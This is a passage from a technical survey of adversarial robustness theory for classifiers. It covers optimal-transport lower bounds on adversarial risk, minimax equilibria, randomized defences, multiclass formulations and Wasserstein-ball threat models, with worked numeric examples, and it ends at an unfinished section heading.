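If an input with label 0 and an input with label 1 are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong.

To turn this into a bound on the risk, take a coupling γ of P₀ and P₁. It pairs inputs of one class with inputs of the other, whereas the couplings in earlier sections paired clean points with perturbed ones. Define

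D_ε(P₀, P₁) = inf over γ of γ( d(x₀, x₁) > 2ε ),

the least mass that must be paired across a distance greater than 2ε. Under the best coupling, a share 1 − D_ε of the pairs are close enough to merge, and each of these pairs causes at least one error. Each class holds half the data, so every region A has an adversarial risk of at least ½[1 − D_ε].

Strassen's theorem shows that some regions come as close to this bound as one likes. It is the same duality that the first section used to test whether Q lies in the ball around P, now applied to the two classes at distance 2ε:

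D_ε(P₀, P₁) = sup { P₁(B) − P₀(B^2ε) : B closed },

where B^2ε is the set of points at distance at most 2ε from B. Given a closed set B, let the learner choose A = B^ε. An input in B with label 1 is then safe, because every point within ε of it is in A. An input with label 0 can reach A only if it lies within 2ε of B. The adversarial risk of A is therefore at most

½[ P₀(B^2ε) + 1 − P₁(B) ],

which approaches ½[1 − D_ε] as B approaches the supremum. Hence

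lowest adversarial risk = ½[1 − D_ε(P₀, P₁)].

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a version of this formula in which two inputs conflict if the attacker can move both to some common point. In ℝ^d with a norm, this is the same as being at most 2ε apart. The two conditions can differ in spaces without midpoints, such as a space of only two points at distance 1. If each point holds one class and ε = 0.5, the attacker cannot move anything and the best classifier makes no errors, but D_ε is 0, so the formula gives an error of 0.5. Pydi and Jog state the formula for every Polish space, but this example shows that it needs midpoints, which their minimax theorems for such spaces assume.

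For two samples of n equally weighted points, one from each class, computing D_ε is a matching problem. Two points from different classes are linked if they are at most 2ε apart. If the largest matching has m pairs, then D_ε = 1 − m/n and the lowest adversarial risk is m/(2n). Bhagoji and colleagues point out that in finite spaces their result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem. By this theorem, the largest matching has as many pairs as the smallest set of points that touches every link. The points in that set are the examples that the best classifier misclassifies under attack.

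Pydi and Jog extend the formula to unequal classes. If label 0 is T ≥ 1 times as common as label 1, the lowest risk is

(1/(T + 1)) · [ 1 − inf { D_ε(q, P₁) : q ≤ T·P₀ } ],

where q is a probability distribution that nowhere exceeds T·P₀. In effect, the attacker pairs the whole of the rarer class with the most convenient part of the commoner one. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, show that the two-class game is equivalent to optimal partial transport, in which some mass may stay unmatched.

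### An example with four points

Let P₀ have half its mass at 0 and half at 3, let P₁ have half at 1 and half at 6, and let ε = 0.5. The only inputs of different classes within 2ε = 1 of each other are those at 0 and 1. At most half the mass can be paired within that distance, so D_ε = 0.5, and no classifier has an adversarial risk below ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The attacker reaches this value by moving the masses at 0 and 1 to 0.5. Half of each class is then at 0.5, so the learner must get one of these halves wrong.

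There are at least two best regions for the learner. Strassen's formula attains its supremum at both B = {6} and B = {1, 6}, which give the regions [5.5, 6.5] and [0.5, 1.5] ∪ [5.5, 6.5]. The smaller region misclassifies the input at 1, so its error is 0.25 even without an attack. The larger region makes no errors without an attack, but the attacker can raise its error to 0.25 by moving the input at 0 to 0.5. Both regions have the lowest possible adversarial risk, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

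If label 0 is three times as common as label 1, the formula gives ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125. Here q puts all its mass at 0, where it can be paired with the half of P₁ at 1. The best learner accepts errors on the inputs at 1, which now make up an eighth of the data.

### The smallest distance between two balls

Suppose the attacker moves first and the learner knows Q₀ and Q₁. The total variation distance between them is

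TV(Q₀, Q₁) = sup over A of [ Q₁(A) − Q₀(A) ],

the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set. Since r(A, Q₀, Q₁) = ½[1 − (Q₁(A) − Q₀(A))], the learner's lowest error is ½[1 − TV(Q₀, Q₁)]. The attacker therefore wants the two distributions to be as close as possible in total variation. Total variation is also a transport cost, the least mass that has to move at all to turn Q₀ into Q₁, which makes it D_ε at ε = 0.

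Pydi and Jog prove that in spaces with midpoints

D_ε(P₀, P₁) = min { TV(Q₀, Q₁) : W∞(P₀, Q₀) ≤ ε, W∞(P₁, Q₁) ≤ ε },

and they note that *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) presents a similar result. To see that the minimum is no larger than D_ε, take the best coupling of P₀ and P₁, move both members of every pair within 2ε to their midpoint, and leave the other pairs alone. The resulting Q₀ and Q₁ lie in the balls and share a mass of at least 1 − D_ε.

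For the other direction, let Q₀ and Q₁ be any distributions in the balls. We can move mass from P₀ to Q₀, then to Q₁, and finally to P₁, keeping as much as possible in place in the middle step. The mass that stays in place in that step moves at most ε in each of the other two, or 2ε in total. Only the remaining mass, which is TV(Q₀, Q₁), can move farther than 2ε, so D_ε ≤ TV(Q₀, Q₁).

The two orders of play therefore give the same value. Knowing the classifier in advance doesn't help an attacker who has found the best pair of distributions.

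However, an attacker who moves first may need to split mass. Suppose P₀ has all its mass at 0, P₁ has half at −1 and half at 1, and ε = 0.5. The attacker can make the two classes identical by sending half of P₀ to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and moving each half of P₁ to the nearer of those points. The error is then 0.5. If all of P₀ had to go to one place, it could overlap with only half of P₁, and the learner could reduce the error to 0.25.

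Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the game for Gaussian classes with a common covariance and opposite means. Suppose the means are (2, 0.3) and (−2, −0.3), the covariance is the identity, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The best attack shifts each class towards the other by 0.5 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second. The means become (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second coordinate no longer helps separate the classes, and the best classifier uses only the sign of the first. Its error is 6.7% under attack and 2.3% on clean data. The best classifier for clean data uses both coordinates, and its error is 7.3% under attack and 2.2% on clean data.

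### When a pure equilibrium exists

Even if both orders of play have the same value, an equilibrium may not exist, because there may be no best region or no best pair of distributions. Pydi and Jog prove three minimax theorems that differ in what they establish about existence.

| Input space | Class shares | Same value in either order | A best attack exists | A best region exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
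| ℝ^d with a norm | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polish space with midpoints | Equal | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Polish space with midpoints | Any | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

In all three cases, for every δ > 0 there is an approximate equilibrium in which neither side can gain more than δ by changing its choice. Only the result for ℝ^d guarantees an exact pure equilibrium.

The proof for ℝ^d comes from robust statistics. In a hypothesis test, a statistician observes a data point and decides which of two distributions produced it. In a robust test, each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the statistician wants a low error under the worst member of each set. The learner's problem is a robust test in which the two sets are W∞ balls. Q₀(A) is the probability of wrongly rejecting hypothesis 0, and Q₁(Aᶜ) is the probability of wrongly accepting it.

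Peter Huber and Volker Strassen solved this problem in 1973 for sets described by 2-alternating capacities. For a W∞ ball around P, let v(A) = P(A⊕ε), the highest probability that any distribution in the ball gives to A. This is a capacity, meaning that it is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the whole space, never decreases as A grows, and satisfies two continuity conditions. It is 2-alternating if every two sets A and B satisfy

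v(A ∪ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) − v(A ∩ B).

Pydi and Jog derive this from the facts that the expansion of a union is the union of the expansions, and that the expansion of an intersection lies inside the intersection of the expansions. The inequality can be strict. If P puts all its mass at 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the sets {0} and {1} each have v = 1, their union also has v = 1, and their intersection is empty, so it has v = 0.

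Huber and Strassen's theorem then gives a least favourable pair, one distribution from each ball, for which the lowest error equals the lowest worst-case error over the two balls. This reduces a problem about two infinite sets to testing one distribution against another. However, not every best test for the pair is robust. In the four-point example, the region {6} is a best response to the attack that merges 0 and 1, but an attacker who sees this region can also move the input at 6 out of it.

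### An attacker who pays for every move

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a game of this kind has no pure equilibrium. This does not contradict Pydi and Jog, because the attackers differ. Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff, equal to λ times either the share of the data moved or the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1. (Pydi and Jog describe the penalty as a replacement for the limit on each input, but Pinot and colleagues keep that limit as well.)

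The four-point example shows why the penalty matters, because it has no pure equilibrium when the attacker's penalty is 0.2 times the share of the data moved. The inputs at 0 and at 1 each make up a quarter of the data, so moving either adds a penalty of 0.05 and is worthwhile only if it causes an error. Moving both to 0.5 can't be a best response to any region, because the region gives 0.5 one label, which is correct for one of the two inputs. But unless both inputs move to 0.5, the learner can classify everything correctly, and the attacker then has a reason to move something else.

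The order of play now matters. A learner who plays first can choose [0.5, 1.5] ∪ [5.5, 6.5], and the attacker then moves only the input at 0, for a payoff of 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2. An attacker who plays first has to move both inputs and gets 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. A learner who plays first can also hold the attacker to 0.15 by tossing a coin to label the point 0.5. Each of the two moves then succeeds half the time and adds 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075 to the payoff. This agrees with another theorem of Pinot and colleagues, that for every deterministic classifier some mixture of two classifiers has a lower penalized risk.

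Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can exist without a penalty, and give an example with two Gaussian classes. They call this equilibrium trivial because the attacker moves every point towards the decision boundary, including points that cannot cross it. They consider this unrealistic, since a real attacker has limited resources and wants to avoid detection. That is a good reason to study the penalized game, but the usual definition of robust accuracy includes no penalty.

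Pinot and colleagues also conclude that no deterministic defence withstands every attack. This is true in the sense that the attacker always has a new best reply once the learner has adapted to the old one. But a best deterministic classifier can still exist. In the penalized example, the region [0.5, 1.5] ∪ [5.5, 6.5] has a worst-case payoff of 0.2, and no other region does better.

### Choosing from a limited set of classifiers

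A pure equilibrium can also fail to exist without a penalty if the learner can use only some regions. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with ε = 1, where all of class 0 is at 0 and class 1 is split evenly between −1 and 1. The learner has two classifiers, one that predicts class 1 only below −½ and another that does so only above ½. Either one alone has an adversarial risk of 1.

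If the learner picks one of them by a fair coin toss, an input at 0 can move to −1 or to 1, but either move fools only one of the two classifiers. The inputs of class 1 can all move to 0, where both classifiers misclassify them. The risk is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. If the attacker sends half the mass at 0 to each side, neither player can improve, so this is a mixed equilibrium, one in which players may randomize.

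The coin toss helps only because the choice of classifiers is limited. A classifier that always predicts class 0 has a risk of ½, whatever the attacker does. By the formula, no classifier can do better, because every input of class 1 is within 2ε of 0, so D_ε = 0.

Meunier and colleagues prove that if the learner may randomize, the optimal expected loss is the same whether the learner or the attacker moves first. This holds for any family of classifiers with a bounded, nonnegative loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input. A best attack always exists. A best randomized classifier exists if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them; otherwise, only approximate equilibria are guaranteed. Randomizing makes the expected loss linear in the learner's strategy, as it already is in the attacker's distribution, so a standard minimax theorem applies. Pydi and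 Jog cannot use that theorem because they represent classifiers as regions, and an average of two regions is not generally a region.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) cites Pinot and colleagues to say that the deterministic game does not always have a pure equilibrium. The two classifiers of Meunier and colleagues are a better example of this, because their attacker is not penalized.

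For two classes in ℝ^d and the zero-one loss, randomizing over all regions cannot lower the worst-case error, because every region, and therefore every mixture of regions, has at least the equilibrium error against the equilibrium attack. Randomizing can help when the learner has to choose from a restricted family, such as the networks of one architecture. In 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues found that mixtures of networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over 1% in robust accuracy. Training took about four times as long as standard adversarial training for a mixture of two networks, and about twelve times as long for a mixture of four.

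### More than two classes

With three or more classes, randomizing can help even when the learner can choose any classifier. In one example, three equally common classes lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and ε = 0.5. The attacker can move any two classes to the midpoint between them, but cannot bring all three together. A class is safe only if the classifier gives its label to the midpoints of both adjacent sides. Any two classes share a midpoint, and a deterministic classifier gives that midpoint only one label, so it can protect at most one class and its adversarial risk is at least 2/3.

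A learner who labels each midpoint by a fair coin toss between the two nearby classes has a risk of only ½. The attacker can guarantee a risk of at least ½ by sending half of each class to each adjacent midpoint. This cannot happen with two classes, because every conflict is then between one class and the other, so the König–Egerváry theorem applies. That theorem does not hold for a triangle of conflicts.

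García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, therefore let the learner assign probabilities to the K labels at every input. Write μᵢ for the mass of class i, so that the total of each μᵢ is the share of that class. Once the attacker has moved these to μ̃₁, …, μ̃_K, the learner's best reply is to choose the class with the most mass at each point. The learner's accuracy is then the total mass of the smallest measure Λ that is at least as large as every μ̃ᵢ. Under a W∞ budget, this gives

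lowest adversarial risk = 1 − min { total mass of Λ : Λ ≥ μ̃ᵢ and W∞(μᵢ, μ̃ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i }.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycenter is a single distribution that several given distributions can reach at the lowest total transport cost. Here each class only has to cover part of Λ, and the attacker minimizes Λ's total mass by making the classes overlap as much as the budget allows. In the four-point example, Λ has mass 0.25 at each of 0.5, 3 and 6, a total of 0.75, so the risk is again 0.25. In the triangle, Λ has mass 1/6 at each midpoint, a total of ½.

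They also prove that the problem is equivalent to multimarginal optimal transport, in which one coupling joins all K classes instead of two. The solution forms groups of at most K data points, and the attacker moves each group to a common point. The transport problem is linear, and its dual yields the best classifier. Kim and Kwon report that a best probabilistic classifier and a best attack always exist under mild conditions on the transport cost.

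For a finite dataset, the conflicts form a hypergraph, a graph whose edges may join more than two points. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses this hypergraph to compute the lowest possible error. If a group of examples with different labels can all reach the same point, their probabilities of correct classification under the worst attack must add up to at most 1. If the budget in the triangle rises to 0.58, all three corners can reach the centre, so this limit applies to all three together and the lowest risk rises from ½ to 2/3. The full calculation takes too much computation for large datasets, so the paper also uses faster versions that give a range for the lowest error.

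### Lower bounds and neural networks

The lower bound applies to every neural network, whatever its architecture or training method. If ½[1 − D_ε] is 0.25 for some data distribution and budget, no network can have a robust accuracy above 75% on that distribution with that budget. A higher reported accuracy would mean the attacks in the evaluation had missed some of the worst points.

A low bound doesn't guarantee that we can train a robust network. Suppose class 0 is half at 0 and half at 20, class 1 is all at 10, and ε = 0.5. The bound is zero, but a classifier that can only compare x with one threshold has an error of at least 0.25. Neural networks are far more flexible than a threshold, but training may still fail to find a suitable decision region. Kim and Kwon describe the version of the game that allows all classifiers as a toy model of adversarial training, because it leaves out the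 complexity and non-convexity of neural networks.

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with the error of networks trained on classes 3 and 7 of the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 training images per class and a Euclidean budget. The networks' error was higher than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

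According to the bound, CIFAR-10 should have been the easiest of the three datasets, since an attack needed a much larger budget there to reduce the best possible classifier to chance. Yet training failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two, so overlap between the classes cannot explain the failure. The true gaps may also have been larger than the measured ones, because stronger attacks might have found more errors in the networks.

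For budgets in the ℓ∞ norm, Bhagoji and colleagues found the classes so well separated that the bounds were less informative. When no two training images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, the bound for the sample is zero, and a classifier can reach it by giving each image's label to a small region around that image. Such a classifier may be useless on new images, so a bound of zero is weak evidence that robust classification is possible on the distribution the sample came from.

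## How does the set differ from Wasserstein balls of finite order?

At equal radius, the W∞ ball lies inside the W_p ball for every finite p, because W_p never decreases as p grows. The W2 ball likewise lies inside the W1 ball, so the worst case cannot shrink as p falls.

The four-point example has positive inputs at 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0 and the threshold at 0. The worst cases at radius 0.5 are as follows.

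| Order p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 0.825 | 0.751 | 0.649 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| Worst mean hinge loss | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.786 | 0.775 |

Enlarging the W∞ ball doesn't make it a substitute for a W_p ball. Suppose the largest distance between two inputs of the same class is D. Moving a share m of the data by D gives a W_p distance of at most D·m^(1/p), which is within any positive budget if m is small enough. A W∞ ball that allows the same move must have radius D, and it then allows every input to move anywhere within its class.

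### One price for every input

A W_p budget limits only the average of d(z, z′)^p, which must not exceed ε^p. As Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, explain, an attacker can perturb inputs close to the decision boundary only slightly and spend more of the budget on inputs farther away. To find the best division, one can put a price λ on each unit of d^p:

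sup { E_Q[ℓ] : W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε } = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λε^p + E_P[ sup over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − λ·d(z, z′)^p ) ] }.

The right side is an upper bound. If we add λε^p to the attacker's expected loss and subtract λ·d^p for every move, the subtractions for any attack within the budget average at most λε^p, so the result is at least as large as the original expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues show that, at a positive radius, the best λ makes the two sides equal if the loss is upper semicontinuous and its clean expectation is greater than −∞.

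Once λ is fixed, the attacker can treat each input separately. But all inputs share λ, and its best value depends on the whole dataset. Adding a cluster of inputs near the boundary can raise λ and so change the best move for every other input. Under W∞, the worst point for an input depends only on that input, the loss and ε. The W∞ dual in the second section also has a single multiplier, but it only has to be large enough to rule out moves beyond ε.

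### Causing errors is a knapsack problem

For the zero-one loss, the only useful move takes an input to the nearest misclassified point. Let m_i be the distance from input i to that point, its distance to misclassification, and let p_i be the input's probability. The attacker chooses how much of that probability, v_i, to turn into errors. Under W1, the problem is to

maximize Σ v_i subject to Σ m_i v_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ v_i ≤ p_i.

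Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, point out that this is a fractional knapsack problem: filling a bag of limited capacity with items that can be divided. It is best to take the smallest items first. For W2, m_i² replaces m_i and ε² replaces ε.

| Input | Spent under W1 | Errors under W1 | Spent under W2 | Errors under W2 |
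|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.25 | 0.75125 |

Under either order, the attacker can cause errors on all of the mass at the first three inputs and part of the mass at the fourth. Under W1, the last errors require moving each unit of mass a distance of 2, so the optimal dual multiplier is λ = 1/2. The dual value is then 0.5 × 0.5 plus the mean of max(0, 1 − m_i/2), which is 0.25 + 0.575 = 0.825.

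In this example, a W1 attacker, unlike a W∞ attacker, has to split the input 2.0, moving 0.075 of its mass to 0 and leaving 0.175 in place. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result of Gao and Kleywegt that limits how much splitting a finite-order attack needs. If any distribution attains the worst case around a sample of N points, then a distribution on at most N + 1 points also attains it.

In the example, any positive budget ε raises the worst-case error under W1, which equals ε/0.1 until ε reaches 0.025. Under W∞, the error stays at zero until ε reaches 0.1. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that, in general, a small enough W1 budget adds ε/η to the clean error, where η is the smallest distance to misclassification among the correctly classified inputs.

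A small W1 budget therefore favours classifiers with a large margin η. Take one positive input at 1 and one negative input at −1, equally weighted, and let the classifier be a threshold s between them. With a W∞ budget of 0.2, every threshold between −0.8 and 0.8 has the same adversarial risk, zero. With a W1 budget of 0.2, the worst-case error is 0.4 at s = 0.5 but 0.2 at s = 0, the threshold with the largest margin. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for any finite sample and a small enough W1 budget, the best classifier is the one with the largest margin on the points it classifies correctly, among those with the fewest errors on the sample.

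### The average distance to misclassification

At larger budgets, the W1 problem no longer depends on the smallest margin alone. Ho-Nguyen and Wright relate it to the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure of risk that averages over the worst part of a distribution. Here short distances are bad, so the CVaR at level ρ is the average distance to misclassification over the share ρ of the data with the shortest distances. Formally, with m(z) for the distance at z,

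CVaR_ρ = sup over t > 0 of { t + (1/ρ)·E_P[ min(0, m(z) − t) ] }.

The product ρ·CVaR_ρ is the smallest budget that lets an attacker turn a share ρ of the data into errors. So for ρ between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is at most ρ exactly when ρ·CVaR_ρ ≥ ε. In the example, the closest 82.5% of the data has an average distance of about 0.606, and 0.825 × 0.606 gives the budget of 0.5. If ρ is the lowest worst-case error any classifier can reach under a given attack budget, the classifiers that reach it are also those with the highest CVaR at level ρ.

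The pointwise criterion counts only the inputs whose distance is at most ε. Moving the input 0.9 to 0.51 would leave the W∞ error at 0.5 but raise the W1 error from 0.825 to 0.874. Moving the input 0.4 to 0.51 instead would halve the W∞ error to 0.25 but lower the W1 error only to 0.811.

### Vanishing mass and ever longer moves

For W1 there is a closed form if inputs can lie anywhere in ℝ^d and the loss is convex and Lipschitz continuous in the input. Let Lip(ℓ) be the Lipschitz constant, the highest rate at which the loss can change per unit of distance. Kuhn and colleagues prove that

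sup { E_Q[ℓ] : W1(P, Q) ≤ ε } = E_P[ℓ] + ε·Lip(ℓ).

The left side cannot exceed the right, because the average move is at most ε and each unit of distance adds at most Lip(ℓ) to the loss. The reverse inequality holds because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line and, far enough along a suitable direction, gets arbitrarily close to Lip(ℓ). The attacker can therefore move a share q of the mass a distance ε/q in that direction and let q shrink to zero, which raises the average loss by an amount arbitrarily close to ε Lip(ℓ).

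In the four-point example, the hinge loss has slope −1 at the three inputs below 1. Moving each of them 2/3 to the left uses the whole budget and raises the mean loss from 0.4 to 0.9, so a worst-case distribution exists. If all the data were at 2.0, however, the hinge loss would stay zero until an input had moved left by more than 1. A tenth of the mass could move by 5, to −3, for an expected loss of 0.4. A hundredth could move by 50, for an expected loss of 0.49. Moving a small fraction q of the mass as far as the budget allows gives an expected loss of 0.5 − q, so the supremum is 0.5 and no distribution attains it.

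Under W2, a share q of these data can move at most 0.5/√q. The attacker does best by moving a sixteenth of the mass from 2.0 to 0, for an expected loss of 0.0625. Under W∞, no input can move below 1.5, so the loss stays at zero. Kuhn and colleagues show that a worst-case distribution exists for every p > 1 if P is discrete and the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, as the hinge loss is.

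A worst distribution also exists under W1 if the data space is bounded, but the closed-form formula may then overestimate the loss. If inputs had to lie between −1 and 3, a W1 attack on data at 2.0 could move a sixth of the mass to −1 and reach an expected loss of only 1/3. The formula is therefore only an upper bound for images, because their pixel values are bounded. The same is true for most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the input.

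### When the worst case reduces to one dimension

Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, determine when a worst-case problem over a multidimensional Wasserstein ball reduces to a one-dimensional problem about the loss. Moving an input by t changes its loss by at most t·Lip(ℓ), so every loss distribution the attacker can produce lies in a one-dimensional W_p ball of radius ε·Lip(ℓ) around the clean loss distribution. That ball may also contain distributions that no attack produces, so in general it gives only an upper bound on the worst case.

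Huang and colleagues prove that when p > 1, the loss is convex and risk is measured by expected loss, the bound is exact for every P and ε only if the loss is a maximum of affine functions whose slopes all have the same dual norm. The dual norm of a slope is the affine function's highest rate of increase over all directions of unit length. The worst expected loss is then E_P[ℓ] + ε·Lip(ℓ). The absolute value |x| meets this condition because its slopes are −1 and 1, but the hinge loss does not because one of its slopes is 0.

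Moving the input by ε can increase a loss of this form by exactly ε·Lip(ℓ) from any starting point. A W∞ attacker can therefore reach the worst expected loss over the W1 ball, and because the balls are nested, every order in between gives the same value. Wherever this reduction holds for every P and ε, the choice of p does not affect the worst expected loss.

The hinge loss does have an exact reduction if one measures risk by (E[ℓ^p])^(1/p). For p = 2, this is the root mean square loss, which is 0.543 in the four-point example. Its worst case over the W2 ball is 0.543 + 0.5 = 1.043. For p = 1, every convex Lipschitz loss has an exact reduction, and Huang and colleagues extend this result from the expected loss to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

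The conditions are stricter for classification with fixed labels. If the risk depends on y·f(x), where f is the classifier's score and y is −1 or 1, the attacker may need to raise f for one class and lower it for the other. Both must be possible at the full rate from every input. Only affine functions have this property under Euclidean distance, but some nonlinear functions also have it under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes in all coordinates. One example is x₁ + g(x₂) when g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A nonlinear network with a Euclidean budget therefore has no such reduction that works for all data distributions and budgets, so one has to approximate.

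### Small budgets and the gradient of the loss

A small budget permits an approximation based on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Write g(z) for the dual norm of this gradient at z. If attacks are limited in the ℓ∞ norm, g(z) is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. For a Lipschitz loss and p > 1, the 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues gives the expansions

W∞: worst expected loss = E_P[ℓ] + ε·E_P[g] + o(ε),

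W_p: worst expected loss = E_P[ℓ] + ε·(E_P[g^q])^(1/q) + o(ε), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here o(ε) is an error that becomes negligible relative to ε as ε shrinks. The formulas follow from a constrained maximization. Moving z a short distance t(z) in the best direction raises its loss by about t(z)·g(z), so the attacker maximizes E_P[t·g] subject to E_P[t^p] ≤ ε^p. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is ε·G, where G = (E_P[g^q])^(1/q), and it is attained at t(z) = ε·(g(z)/G)^(q−1).

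Under W∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so every input moves by ε. Under W2, q is 2, so the moves are proportional to g. Suppose two equally likely inputs have g = 1 and g = 3. A W∞ attack moves both by ε and adds 2ε to the expected loss. A W2 attack moves them by 0.447ε and 1.342ε and adds √5·ε, or about 2.236ε. As p approaches 1, the increase in expected loss approaches 3ε.

For W2, G² equals the squared mean of g plus the variance of g. So for small budgets, W2 attacks do noticeably more damage than W∞ attacks only if the loss is much steeper at some inputs than at others.

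In the four-point example with the hinge loss, g is 1 at three inputs and 0 at the fourth. At ε = 0.5, the expansions give the exact increases in mean loss, 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 under W∞ and 0.5 × √0.75 ≈ 0.433 under W2. At ε = 1.5, the W∞ expansion gives a mean loss of 1.525, but the true worst case is 1.65 because the input 2.0 can move to 0.5, where its loss is positive. The finite-order expansion requires p > 1. If all the data are at 2.0, the gradient is zero, but the worst-case mean loss over the W1 ball is still ε above the original loss, however small ε is.

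### Fixing the price instead of the budget

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, simplify the finite-order problem by choosing the price in advance. With a penalty γ and the squared Euclidean distance as the cost, they replace the loss at each input z by

φ_γ(z) = sup over z′ of { ℓ(z′) − γ·‖z′ − z‖² }

and train the model to minimize the mean of φ_γ. This is the W2 dual with λ fixed at γ and without the constant term.

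A large enough penalty makes the inner problem concave. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss curves upward by at most L in any direction, while the penalty term curves downward by 2γ. When γ > L/2, their sum is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. (Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > L for any cost that curves upward by at least 1.) Training alternates between finding this maximum for a sampled input and updating the model at the perturbed input. It converges to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

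A penalty that large allows only small perturbations. At the maximum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty balance, so the input moves by ‖∇ℓ(z′)‖/(2γ), which is less than ‖∇ℓ(z′)‖/L. In the four-point example with the hinge loss and γ = 2, three inputs move by 0.25 and the fourth does not move, which gives a W2 radius of about 0.217. The user chooses γ and learns the corresponding radius afterwards.

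Lowering γ allows larger perturbations but can create several local maxima. For the input 2.0 and γ = 0.1, the best attack moves to −3, where the hinge loss is 4 and the penalty 2.5, for a net value of 1.5. Gradient ascent that starts at 2.0 never gets there, because the slope at 2.0 is zero. (The hinge loss has a kink and so fails the smoothness condition at any γ, but a smooth loss with the same overall shape has the same problem.)

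Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that for large budgets their method becomes a heuristic, like the other training methods of the time. In their 2017 experiments, it matched or beat those methods against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. The guarantee also excludes networks with ReLU activations, because ReLU is not smooth. They prove that finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth activations instead.

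For any γ, the dual gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss over the W2 ball of radius ε, namely γε² plus the mean of φ_γ. This certificate also bounds the adversarial risk with budget ε, because the W2 ball contains the W∞ ball of the same radius. The bound is tightest at the radius that γ corresponds to. With γ = 2 in the example, it is exact for the W2 ball of radius 0.217, but at radius 0.5 it gives 0.994, while the true W2 value is 0.833 and the adversarial risk is 0.775.

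### Which threat each set describes

W∞ is the right model for an attacker who must keep every altered input inconspicuous, because a large change to one photograph is no less noticeable when the changes to others are small. The W∞ bound also lets us determine whether a particular input is safe without knowing the rest of the data.

A finite-order ball of the same radius includes clearly visible changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images are at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. A W1 budget of 8/255 then allows an attacker to replace 3.1% of the images with any others, leaving the rest unchanged. Under W2, the share is about 0.1%. The labels stay fixed, so a picture of a cat can become a picture of a dog that still has the label "cat", and a classifier that recognizes the dog is counted as wrong. The assumption that perturbations preserve the true label therefore fails for part of the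 data, even when the radius ε is small.

Finite orders make more sense when the limit is on a total or an average. For example, an attacker may have a fixed amount of money or computing time for all inputs combined. Natural changes can also be uneven across inputs. If a new camera blurs a few photographs badly and most of them hardly at all, a W∞ ball that contains the new data must have a radius as large as the worst blur, and it then allows every photograph to change by that much. A W1 or W2 ball can contain the same data with a much smaller radius. W2 is a compromise between W1 and W∞, since it allows a few large changes but penalizes them heavily.

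The same ε therefore represents a different threat depending on the Wasserstein order. Robust accuracy measured with pointwise attacks is only an upper bound on accuracy under a W1 or W2 budget of the same size.

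## How do trained networks fare when the attacker can share out the budget?

Image classifiers trained to resist pointwise attacks lose far more accuracy when the attacker has a W2 budget of the same size. One small CIFAR-10 network classifies 84.6% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 55.5% under strong pointwise attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and to at most 25.2% under attacks with a W2 budget of 8/255.

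A pointwise attack leaves most of a W2 budget unused. On this network it turns 29% of the test images into errors, moving each of them by at most ε. If the other images do not move, the mean squared move is at most 0.29ε². An attacker with a W2 budget can use the remaining 0.71ε² to move images whose nearest error is somewhat farther than ε away.

### A first-order attack from 2023

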